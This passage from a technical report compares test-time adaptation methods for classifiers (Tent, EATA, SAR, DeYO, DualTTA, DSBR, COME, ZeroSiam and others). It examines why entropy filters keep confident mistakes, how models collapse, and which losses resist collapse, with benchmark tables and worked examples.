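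The rerun isn't a neutral test of EATA either. Li and Feng set the limit of its cosine test to 0.1 on both datasets. If the running average is even across classes, the lowest possible cosine is 0.14 with the 50 classes of Kinetics50-C, which is above the limit, and 0.06 with the 309 classes of VGGSound-C. A real average is uneven, so some images still pass, but the test probably blocks many useful updates on Kinetics50-C. EATA gained 1.0 points over the unadapted model on Kinetics50-C with a corrupted picture and 7.7 on VGGSound-C with corrupted sound. A looser limit might therefore have narrowed ABPEM's remaining lead.

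All the methods also used the Adam optimiser with the same learning rate. This may not be a fair comparison, because EATA and SAR originally used gradient descent with momentum, and Ma and colleagues found that Tent can lose about ten points when it switches to Adam.

Two papers from 2026 also report results for these methods, but neither contains independent reruns. Huang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Representation Editing for Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation*, give exactly the same figures as Li and Feng for Tent, EATA, SAR and ABPEM on corrupted pictures from Kinetics50-C. The AdaPGC paper has the same averages as Zhao and colleagues for Tent, EATA, SAR and READ, and omits ABPEM. A later paper, *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026), includes Tent, EATA, SAR and ABPEM among its baselines and adds streams in which the sound or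 picture is missing, but it again tests ABPEM only as a whole.

AdaPGC's ablation gives some idea of how much results vary between implementations. Without its three new components, AdaPGC scored 63.8% on Kinetics50-C with a corrupted picture. This version appears to keep only the READ-style losses, and READ scored 62.5% in one paper and 63.4% in another. The three scores span 1.3 points, about half of ABPEM's original lead over READ.

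Newer methods have scored higher than ABPEM on this test. BriMPR reached 65.9%, AdaPGC 66.1% and FIRE (Huang, Wu and Yang) 68.6%. BriMPR and FIRE work mainly by aligning the features of corrupted clips with those of clean ones. AdaPGC works mainly by tracking how each class's features are distributed. None of the three depends on choosing how many classes to include in the entropy.

### A test that would settle the matter

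The missing experiment is truncation by itself on ImageNet-C, with and without a sample filter. It needs four versions of the same method:

| | Every image updates the model | Only images below the entropy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full entropy | Tent | Tent with a filter |
| Principal entropy | truncation alone | truncation with a filter |

All four methods should adapt the same weights with the same optimiser. A ResNet-50 with group norm and a vision transformer would be good models to test, since neither depends on batch statistics. The test streams should include shuffled and class-ordered images, because the ranking of Tent and the filters differs between the two.

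The filter has to use the full entropy in both cases, because otherwise truncation would also change which images pass. For example, the image split between two dog breeds fails the usual threshold of 2.76 on full entropy, but it would pass on its principal entropy with $k = 2$, which is only 0.73.

Because truncation also shrinks the gradient, each version needs its own learning rate, chosen on corruptions outside the final test. A fifth version could use full entropy but rescale each image's gradient to the length it would have under truncation. If this version did as well as principal entropy, the benefit would come from how much weight each image gets.

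The value of $k$ should range from 1 to 1,000. If truncation helps only without the filter, both are probably removing the same harmful updates, and the filter is enough. If truncation helps about as much with the filter as without it, unlikely classes add noise even to confident predictions, and a method such as EATA or SAR could gain accuracy by leaving those classes out.

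## Errors and collapse that an entropy threshold does not stop

Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes is given a photograph of a dog and assigns wolf a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.1. The entropy is 0.33, far below the threshold of 2.76 that EATA and SAR use, so both methods would learn from this image. EATA would give it about eleven times the weight of an image at the threshold. Truncating the entropy to the two most likely classes would change nothing, because no other class has any probability. All three methods would increase the probability of wolf, the wrong class.

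Sample filters and class truncation share this weakness because both measure reliability by the model's own probabilities.

### How often the selected images are wrong

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* finds that only about 60 to 70% of predictions on selected images match the true labels. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows what share of the test images each filter selected and how many of those were classified correctly. The DeYO filter adds a second test to the entropy threshold. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in four styles, from clip art to photographs.

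| Filter | ImageNet-C, selected | of which correct | Office-Home, selected | of which correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 11.7% | 60% | 29.7% | 49% |
| SAR | 13.1% | 63% | 31.8% | 59% |
| DeYO | 13.7% | 67% | 31.7% | 63% |

On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, 28% of the test images were selected, and 15% were both selected and classified correctly. This means 54% of the selected images were classified correctly, so the range of 60 to 70% is slightly too high.

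The filters do improve on using every image. Before adaptation, the paper's ResNet-50 with group norm classifies 31% of severely corrupted ImageNet-C images correctly, and its vision transformer 40%. But the shares of selected images look low compared with the original papers, where EATA used 52% of the images on average at the highest severity and SAR used 25% on severe Gaussian noise. A looser filter would admit less certain predictions and probably more mistakes, so this difference doesn't make the filters look better.

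### Predictions that depend on the background

Confident mistakes can have a systematic cause. If most water birds in the training photographs are over water, a network can learn to recognise the water instead of the bird, and may then confidently misclassify a water bird on land. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, examined this on Waterbirds, a two-class dataset with a group for each of the four combinations of bird and background. In the group where the model did worst, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy also had the lowest accuracy, so an entropy filter would be most likely to keep the images the model
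most often misclassified.

Their explanation uses a linear classifier with two classes. An image has features $v$, the classifier has weights $\theta$, and the score $a = \theta \cdot v$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. If $p$ is the probability of the positive class, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the score is $-a\,p(1-p)$. A descent step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the gap between the two classes' average scores by

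$$\eta\,a\,p(1-p)\;v\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average features of the two classes in the test data. If this is negative, the step brings the classes closer together, and Lee and colleagues call the image harmful.

In an invented example, a model has two features, shape and background, with weights of 1 and 3. In the test data, shape is 0.5 higher on average for the positive class than for the negative class, but background is 0.6 lower because its correlation with the class has reversed since training.

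| | Shape | Background | Score | Probability | Entropy | Gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.95 | 0.205 | shrinks |
| Image B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.475 | widens |

EATA's threshold for two classes is 0.277, so it would keep the harmful image and discard the helpful one.

DeYO (Destroy Your Object) is designed to detect such cases by cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps local texture and colour. If the probability of the predicted class drops sharply, the prediction depended on shape, which Lee and colleagues assume still correlates with the label at test time. DeYO updates the model only on images with low entropy and a large drop, giving more weight to those with lower entropy and larger drops. The test requires one extra forward pass.

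The table compares the accuracy (in percent) of DeYO and earlier methods. ColoredMNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour misleads the classifier at test time.

| Test | Unadapted | Tent | EATA | SAR | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 64.9 | 54.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| ColoredMNIST, worst group | 20.1 | 9.8 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 67.4 |
| ImageNet-C, shuffled, ResNet-50 (batch norm) | 18.0 | 43.1 | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
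| ImageNet-C, class order, ResNet-50 (group norm) | 30.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-C, class order, vision transformer | 29.9 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 62.3 |

In the two tests with misleading features, all three earlier methods reduced accuracy on the worst group, while DeYO improved it by a large margin. On shuffled ImageNet-C images, where shape and background are less likely to conflict, DeYO beat EATA by less than a point.

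DeYO still fails on some streams. On the class-ordered stream, the transformer's accuracy on shot noise was 36.0% with a standard deviation of 25.2 points, so some runs probably collapsed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* reports five runs of DeYO on zoom blur that differed only in the random seed. The final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so choosing the run with the lowest entropy wouldn't have helped.

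Shape is also a poor guide when an object's texture identifies it. On Office-Home, DeYO reached 59.1% accuracy, no better than the unadapted model, while Tent, which adapted on every image, reached 61.1%.

### Raising the entropy of likely mistakes

*Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* introduces DualTTA, which keeps DeYO's shuffled copy and adds a second one that should leave the content unchanged. DualTTA makes the second copy by randomly changing the mean and standard deviation of the network's activations, which affects style more than shape. It then measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops in each copy.

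- Likely correct: the drop is above 0.4 after shuffling and below 0.7 after the style change. DualTTA minimises the entropy of these predictions.
- Likely wrong: the drop is below 0.4 after shuffling and above 0.7 after the style change. DualTTA maximises their entropy, at half the strength.

A probability can only drop by more than 0.7 if it starts above 0.7. With a thousand classes, such a prediction has an entropy of at most 2.68, so every image in the likely-wrong group would pass the threshold in EATA and SAR. DualTTA therefore raises the entropy of images that an entropy filter would keep for entropy minimisation.

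Maximising entropy reverses the gradient. In the five-class example, the cosine between the entropy gradient and the labelled gradient was −0.40 when the runner-up was correct, so reversing the update gives +0.40. If the top class was correct, the reversed update has a cosine of −0.81. Whether maximising entropy helps therefore depends on how well DualTTA separates likely-correct images from likely-wrong ones. On impulse noise, the model had classified 71% of the likely-correct images correctly and 82% of the likely-wrong ones incorrectly. The 71% is only slightly better than DeYO's 67% on ImageNet-C as a whole. The 82% is less impressive when compared with the error rates on all impulse-noise images, which are 64% for the unadapted transformer and 78% for the ResNet-50 with group norm.

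By the paper's count, DualTTA uses 25.8% of ImageNet-C images and treats 77% of them appropriately. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the other filters, because they include wrong predictions whose entropy DualTTA correctly raises.

At the highest severity, DualTTA averaged 63.0% accuracy on the transformer, against 62.4% for EATA, but 41.8% on the ResNet-50 with group norm, against 45.4%. DualTTA beat EATA by 2.6 points on the batch-norm network. However, the DualTTA paper reports an unadapted accuracy of 0.8% for that network, where other studies measured 18%, and DualTTA's 44.5% is below the 47.8% reported in EATA's original paper. Removing the maximisation step lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on ColoredMNIST and by half a point or less on PACS and Office-Home, so most of DualTTA's advantage there seems to come from choosing images.

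### Learning from wrong predictions alone

Tent can improve a model even when it adapts on images the model initially misclassified. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues removed every image that the model initially classified correctly, ran Tent on the rest, and tested the adapted model on separate images. With Gaussian noise at severity 3, accuracy rose by 10.5 percentage points, compared with 12.4 when Tent used all the images. Even after they removed every image whose true class was among the model's top ten predictions, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

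This is surprising if we consider each image's gradient alone, because raising the probability of a wrong top class usually opposes the update that training on the true label would give. Press and colleagues explain it by looking at groups of images. Entropy minimisation pulls the features of similar images together and pushes the resulting clusters apart. Misclassified images may still resemble others of their own class, and tightening those clusters can improve the features of all the images.

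They followed this process in a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on 16 groups of ImageNet classes, tracking the silhouette score and the shift distance. The silhouette score is high when each image's features are much closer to their own cluster than to neighbouring ones. The shift distance is the average distance between the cluster centres and the matching class averages for clean images. In more than 98% of cases, the silhouette score rose both while accuracy was improving and after it had started to fall. The shift distance hardly changed while accuracy was improving but grew once it started to fall, and larger increases went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). The clusters therefore stay tight but drift away from where the classifier was trained to recognise them.

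These are correlations, and they describe slow failure over many steps rather than a sudden collapse within one test set. They still explain why entropy can be low whether adaptation succeeds or fails, and why removing uncertain images may not stop the drift.

The result also doesn't hold under harsher conditions. In *ZeroSiam*, Chen, Niu and colleagues ran a similar test at the highest severity, with one image at a time and five networks without batch norm. They let each method learn only from images the unadapted model had misclassified, then measured accuracy on all images. Tent's average fell to 21.7%, below the unadapted model's 29.0%, while SAR reached 33.8%, EATA 33.5% and DeYO 29.8%. DeYO had reached 44.0% when it could learn from every image, so its second test clearly didn't remove enough of the mistakes. The two experiments differ in severity and network, but the kind of error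 may also matter, since mistakes that all favour one class can't cancel out.

### Clusters that merge before adaptation

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues found such a bias in models before any adaptation. Their study of medical images, *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, compares how often a model predicts each class before and after entropy minimisation.

| Test data | Most over-predicted class | True share | Before | After |
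|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-C, fog, severity 5 | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The tissue model was trained to detect breast cancer on slides from one hospital. During adaptation, its moderate bias on hospital 4's slides shrank, but its strong bias on hospital 5's slides grew until it classified every sample as normal. On the fog images, the unadapted model already classified a quarter of all images as geysers.

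Nielen and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the features. A distribution shift can move one class's cluster across the decision boundary and into another's. Tent adapts only the normalisation layers, so the boundary stays fixed, and images with similar features get similar gradients. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster on the wrong side of the boundary. The model assigns more images to the dominant class, so its bias towards that class is stronger at the next update.

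This may explain why SAR's entropy filter couldn't prevent collapse in fog by itself.

The study's remedy, DSBR (distribution shift bias reduction), keeps every image and reduces the influence of over-predicted classes. If $\hat P_k$ is a running estimate of how often the model predicts class $k$, each image with that top class gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{C\,\hat P_k}$$

A class that receives an equal share of predictions has a weight of 1. Once the running estimate of geyser's share reaches 25.5%, each geyser prediction gets a weight of about 0.004. The wrong predictions still push the model in the wrong direction, but they can no longer outweigh the other classes.

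On shuffled ImageNet-C images at the highest severity, DSBR raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with group norm to 49.7%, compared with 36.7% for SAR and 44.1% for DeYO. On the transformer, DSBR reached 64.9% and SAR 54.2%. The comparison doesn't include EATA. DSBR needs a good estimate of the class frequencies, which is difficult to get when images arrive in class order. By default, DSBR gives the newest batch a tenth of the weight in this estimate, and the transformer then reached only 42.2% on class-ordered images. Giving the newest batch less weight raised this to 56.2%, still below DeYO's 62.4%.

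DSBR also did well on the tissue slides, with 96.5% accuracy on a ResNet-50, compared with 87.9% for Tent and 87.4% for SAR. The comparison may be unfair to SAR, though. Across four medical datasets and two types of network, its accuracy matched the unadapted model's to the first decimal place in seven of eight cases. With only two classes, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so the average entropy may have been below 0.2, the limit at which SAR resets the model, after nearly every batch.

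*CAMA* corrects a similar bias in models such as CLIP by controlling the average prediction of each batch. Before adapting, it estimates how common each class is from the way the model ranks the classes for each image in the first few batches. A class counts fully when ranked first, half as much when ranked second, and so on. CAMA uses ranks instead of probabilities because softmax magnifies the bias, while ranks limit its effect. It then minimises entropy plus a penalty that applies when the average prediction departs from the estimate. CAMA had the best accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. However, the estimate stays fixed, so it could become misleading if the mix of classes later changes.

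### COME: a share for "don't know"

DSBR and CAMA limit how many images can move to one class. COME (conservatively minimising entropy) changes what the model can be confident about. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) first tried to stop Tent from collapsing under severe snow by tuning a threshold to keep only the images with the lowest entropy, but the model still collapsed.

Their replacement for the loss divides belief between the classes and an extra option, which stands for not knowing. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ and $S = \sum_c e^{z_c}$, the belief in class $c$ and the uncertainty are

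$$b_c = \frac{e^{z_c} - 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{C}{S}$$

These add up to one, and COME minimises their joint entropy, $-\sum_c b_c \log b_c - u \log u$. Here are the two four-class predictions from the start of this report again.

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat | Truck | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: softmax | 0.969 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.007 | |
| Confident: COME | 0.963 | 0.011 | 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
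| Unsure: softmax | 0.455 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | |
| Unsure: COME | 0.354 | 0.174 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.406 |

For the unsure prediction, the largest share now belongs to "don't know", so the loss can fall without the model becoming more confident that it sees a dog. (The formula assumes that no logit is negative, since a negative one would give a negative belief.)

COME subtracts the same amount, $1/S$, from every class's softmax probability and adds it to the uncertainty. Classes with logits near zero lose almost all of their probability. This makes COME similar to pooling the unlikely classes, although Zhang and colleagues designed it for unreliable samples.

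COME also stops the model from lowering its entropy by making all its logits larger. It treats the length of the logit vector as a constant during the backward pass, so the gradient can change the vector's direction but not its length. On a vision transformer, average accuracy was 52.8% with Tent, 52.7% with the extra option alone, 60.9% with the fixed length alone and 61.2% with both. Nearly all of the average gain comes from fixing the length. The extra option helps most in the worst case, raising accuracy from 25.5% to 51.7% when the length is also fixed.

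Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the model's confidence that depends on how uncertain the model was about the image before adaptation. The limit is too loose to explain the results, because with a thousand classes it is within $10^{-400}$ of 1 even when the model was maximally uncertain.

COME is easy to combine with other methods. Replacing ordinary entropy with COME raised SAR's average accuracy from 54.2% to 64.2% and EATA's from 62.1% to 64.5%. On a continual stream without planned resets, SAR collapsed from the fog corruption onwards and averaged 30.4%, while SAR with COME averaged 65.1%. But the improvement depends on the network. When Chen and colleagues combined COME with DeYO on a ResNet-50 with group norm, accuracy on class-ordered images was almost the same as without adaptation.

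### ZeroSiam: a second prediction from the same features

Chen and colleagues argue in *ZeroSiam* that filtering can only be a partial remedy, because it is hard to set a good threshold for every network and corruption, and because even with a perfect threshold, a model could still minimise the entropy of the remaining images by collapsing. Niu, who led the work on EATA and SAR, is a joint first author of the paper.

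ZeroSiam makes two predictions for each image:

1. The network computes the image's features once.
2. The classifier turns these features into a target prediction $p^r$, which the optimiser treats as a constant.
3. A small linear layer transforms the features, and the same classifier turns the result into an online prediction $p^o$.
4. The loss is the entropy of $p^o$ plus a divergence $D$ that measures how far $p^o$ is from $p^r$:

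$$L = H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)$$

At first the linear layer leaves the features unchanged, so the two predictions agree and the first step is the same as Tent's. The layer then quickly learns easy ways to reduce entropy, such as shifting the prediction for every image towards a dominant class. This makes the two predictions differ, and the divergence term counteracts the shift.

The formula alone doesn't exclude collapse, because the entropy and the divergence are both zero if both predictions put all their probability on the same class for every image. The protection must come from the way the two branches change during adaptation, and Chen and colleagues prove under certain assumptions that the entropy settles above a positive minimum. They also found that the added layer improves accuracy even when it doesn't learn. On class-ordered images, Tent's accuracy on a vision transformer was 47.3%.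 A fixed layer with small random changes raised it to 60.7%, and a learned layer raised it to 64.1%.

Across five networks on class-ordered streams, ZeroSiam averaged 52.9%, compared with 40.7% for EATA and 38.8% for SAR. Its lead is largest on small networks, which make more mistakes. On noisy images with a small transformer, ZeroSiam reached 26.5%, EATA 16.3% and SAR 1.6%. In the test that used only misclassified images, ZeroSiam averaged 52.0%, half a point below its result with all images. This result is the strongest evidence that a method can work without reliable samples, though it doesn't show that the wrong predictions supply correct gradients.

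### Ranked entropy: harder copies of the same image

Ranked entropy minimisation compares each image with harder versions of itself to limit how quickly predictions become confident. In *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Han, Na and Hwang (2025) use a vision transformer's attention scores to find the patches most likely to contain the object, then hide a growing share of them to make the harder versions. On ImageNet-C, hiding more patches raised both the error rate and the entropy.

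The method has two losses. The first trains the prediction for each masked copy to match those for less masked copies, which serve as fixed targets. The second applies to every pair of copies in which $x_j$ has more hidden patches than $x_i$:

$$\max\big(0,\; H(x_i) - H(x_j) + m\big)$$

Here $H(x_j)$ is a constant and $m$ is a margin. The loss lowers the easier copy's entropy only until it is $m$ below the harder copy's, and then the gradient is zero. Tent has no such stopping point. But neither loss depends on whether the original prediction is correct, and a confident mistake on the full image becomes the target for its masked copies.

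On a continual ImageNet-C stream, the method reached 60.8% accuracy, compared with 54.8% for SAR, 49.0% for Tent and 64.3% for adaptation with true labels. This comparison did not include EATA. On CIFAR-10-C, the method beat SAR by 17 points, but SAR's resets may again explain much of that gap, since SAR's error rate was identical to the unadapted model's on 10 of the 15 corruptions.

### What a filter adds to these losses

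One reason to keep filters is that they can add little running time. On the same graphics processor, EATA took 197 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 193 for both Tent and ZeroSiam, 280 for DeYO and 382 for SAR. In their survey, Niu and colleagues consider safeguards such as COME and ZeroSiam most useful when ordinary entropy minimisation is likely to collapse, because these safeguards require additional calibration.

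Filters can also work with a new loss, as AdaDEM's gains with EATA and SAR showed. Tent with COME reached 61.2% on the transformer, slightly less than the 62.1% of EATA with ordinary entropy. Combining COME with EATA or SAR gave about 64%, better than either change alone. Some of this improvement may come from EATA's weights and penalty or SAR's flattening, not from their filters.

By contrast, the filters in EATA and DeYO made ZeroSiam less accurate on class-ordered streams. ZeroSiam alone averaged about 55.3% over three networks, compared with 49.0% when combined with EATA and 53.9% when combined with DeYO. Both combinations were still more accurate than EATA alone (40.6%) or DeYO alone (46.5%). If a loss can learn safely from images that the model misclassifies, discarding them probably wastes useful data.
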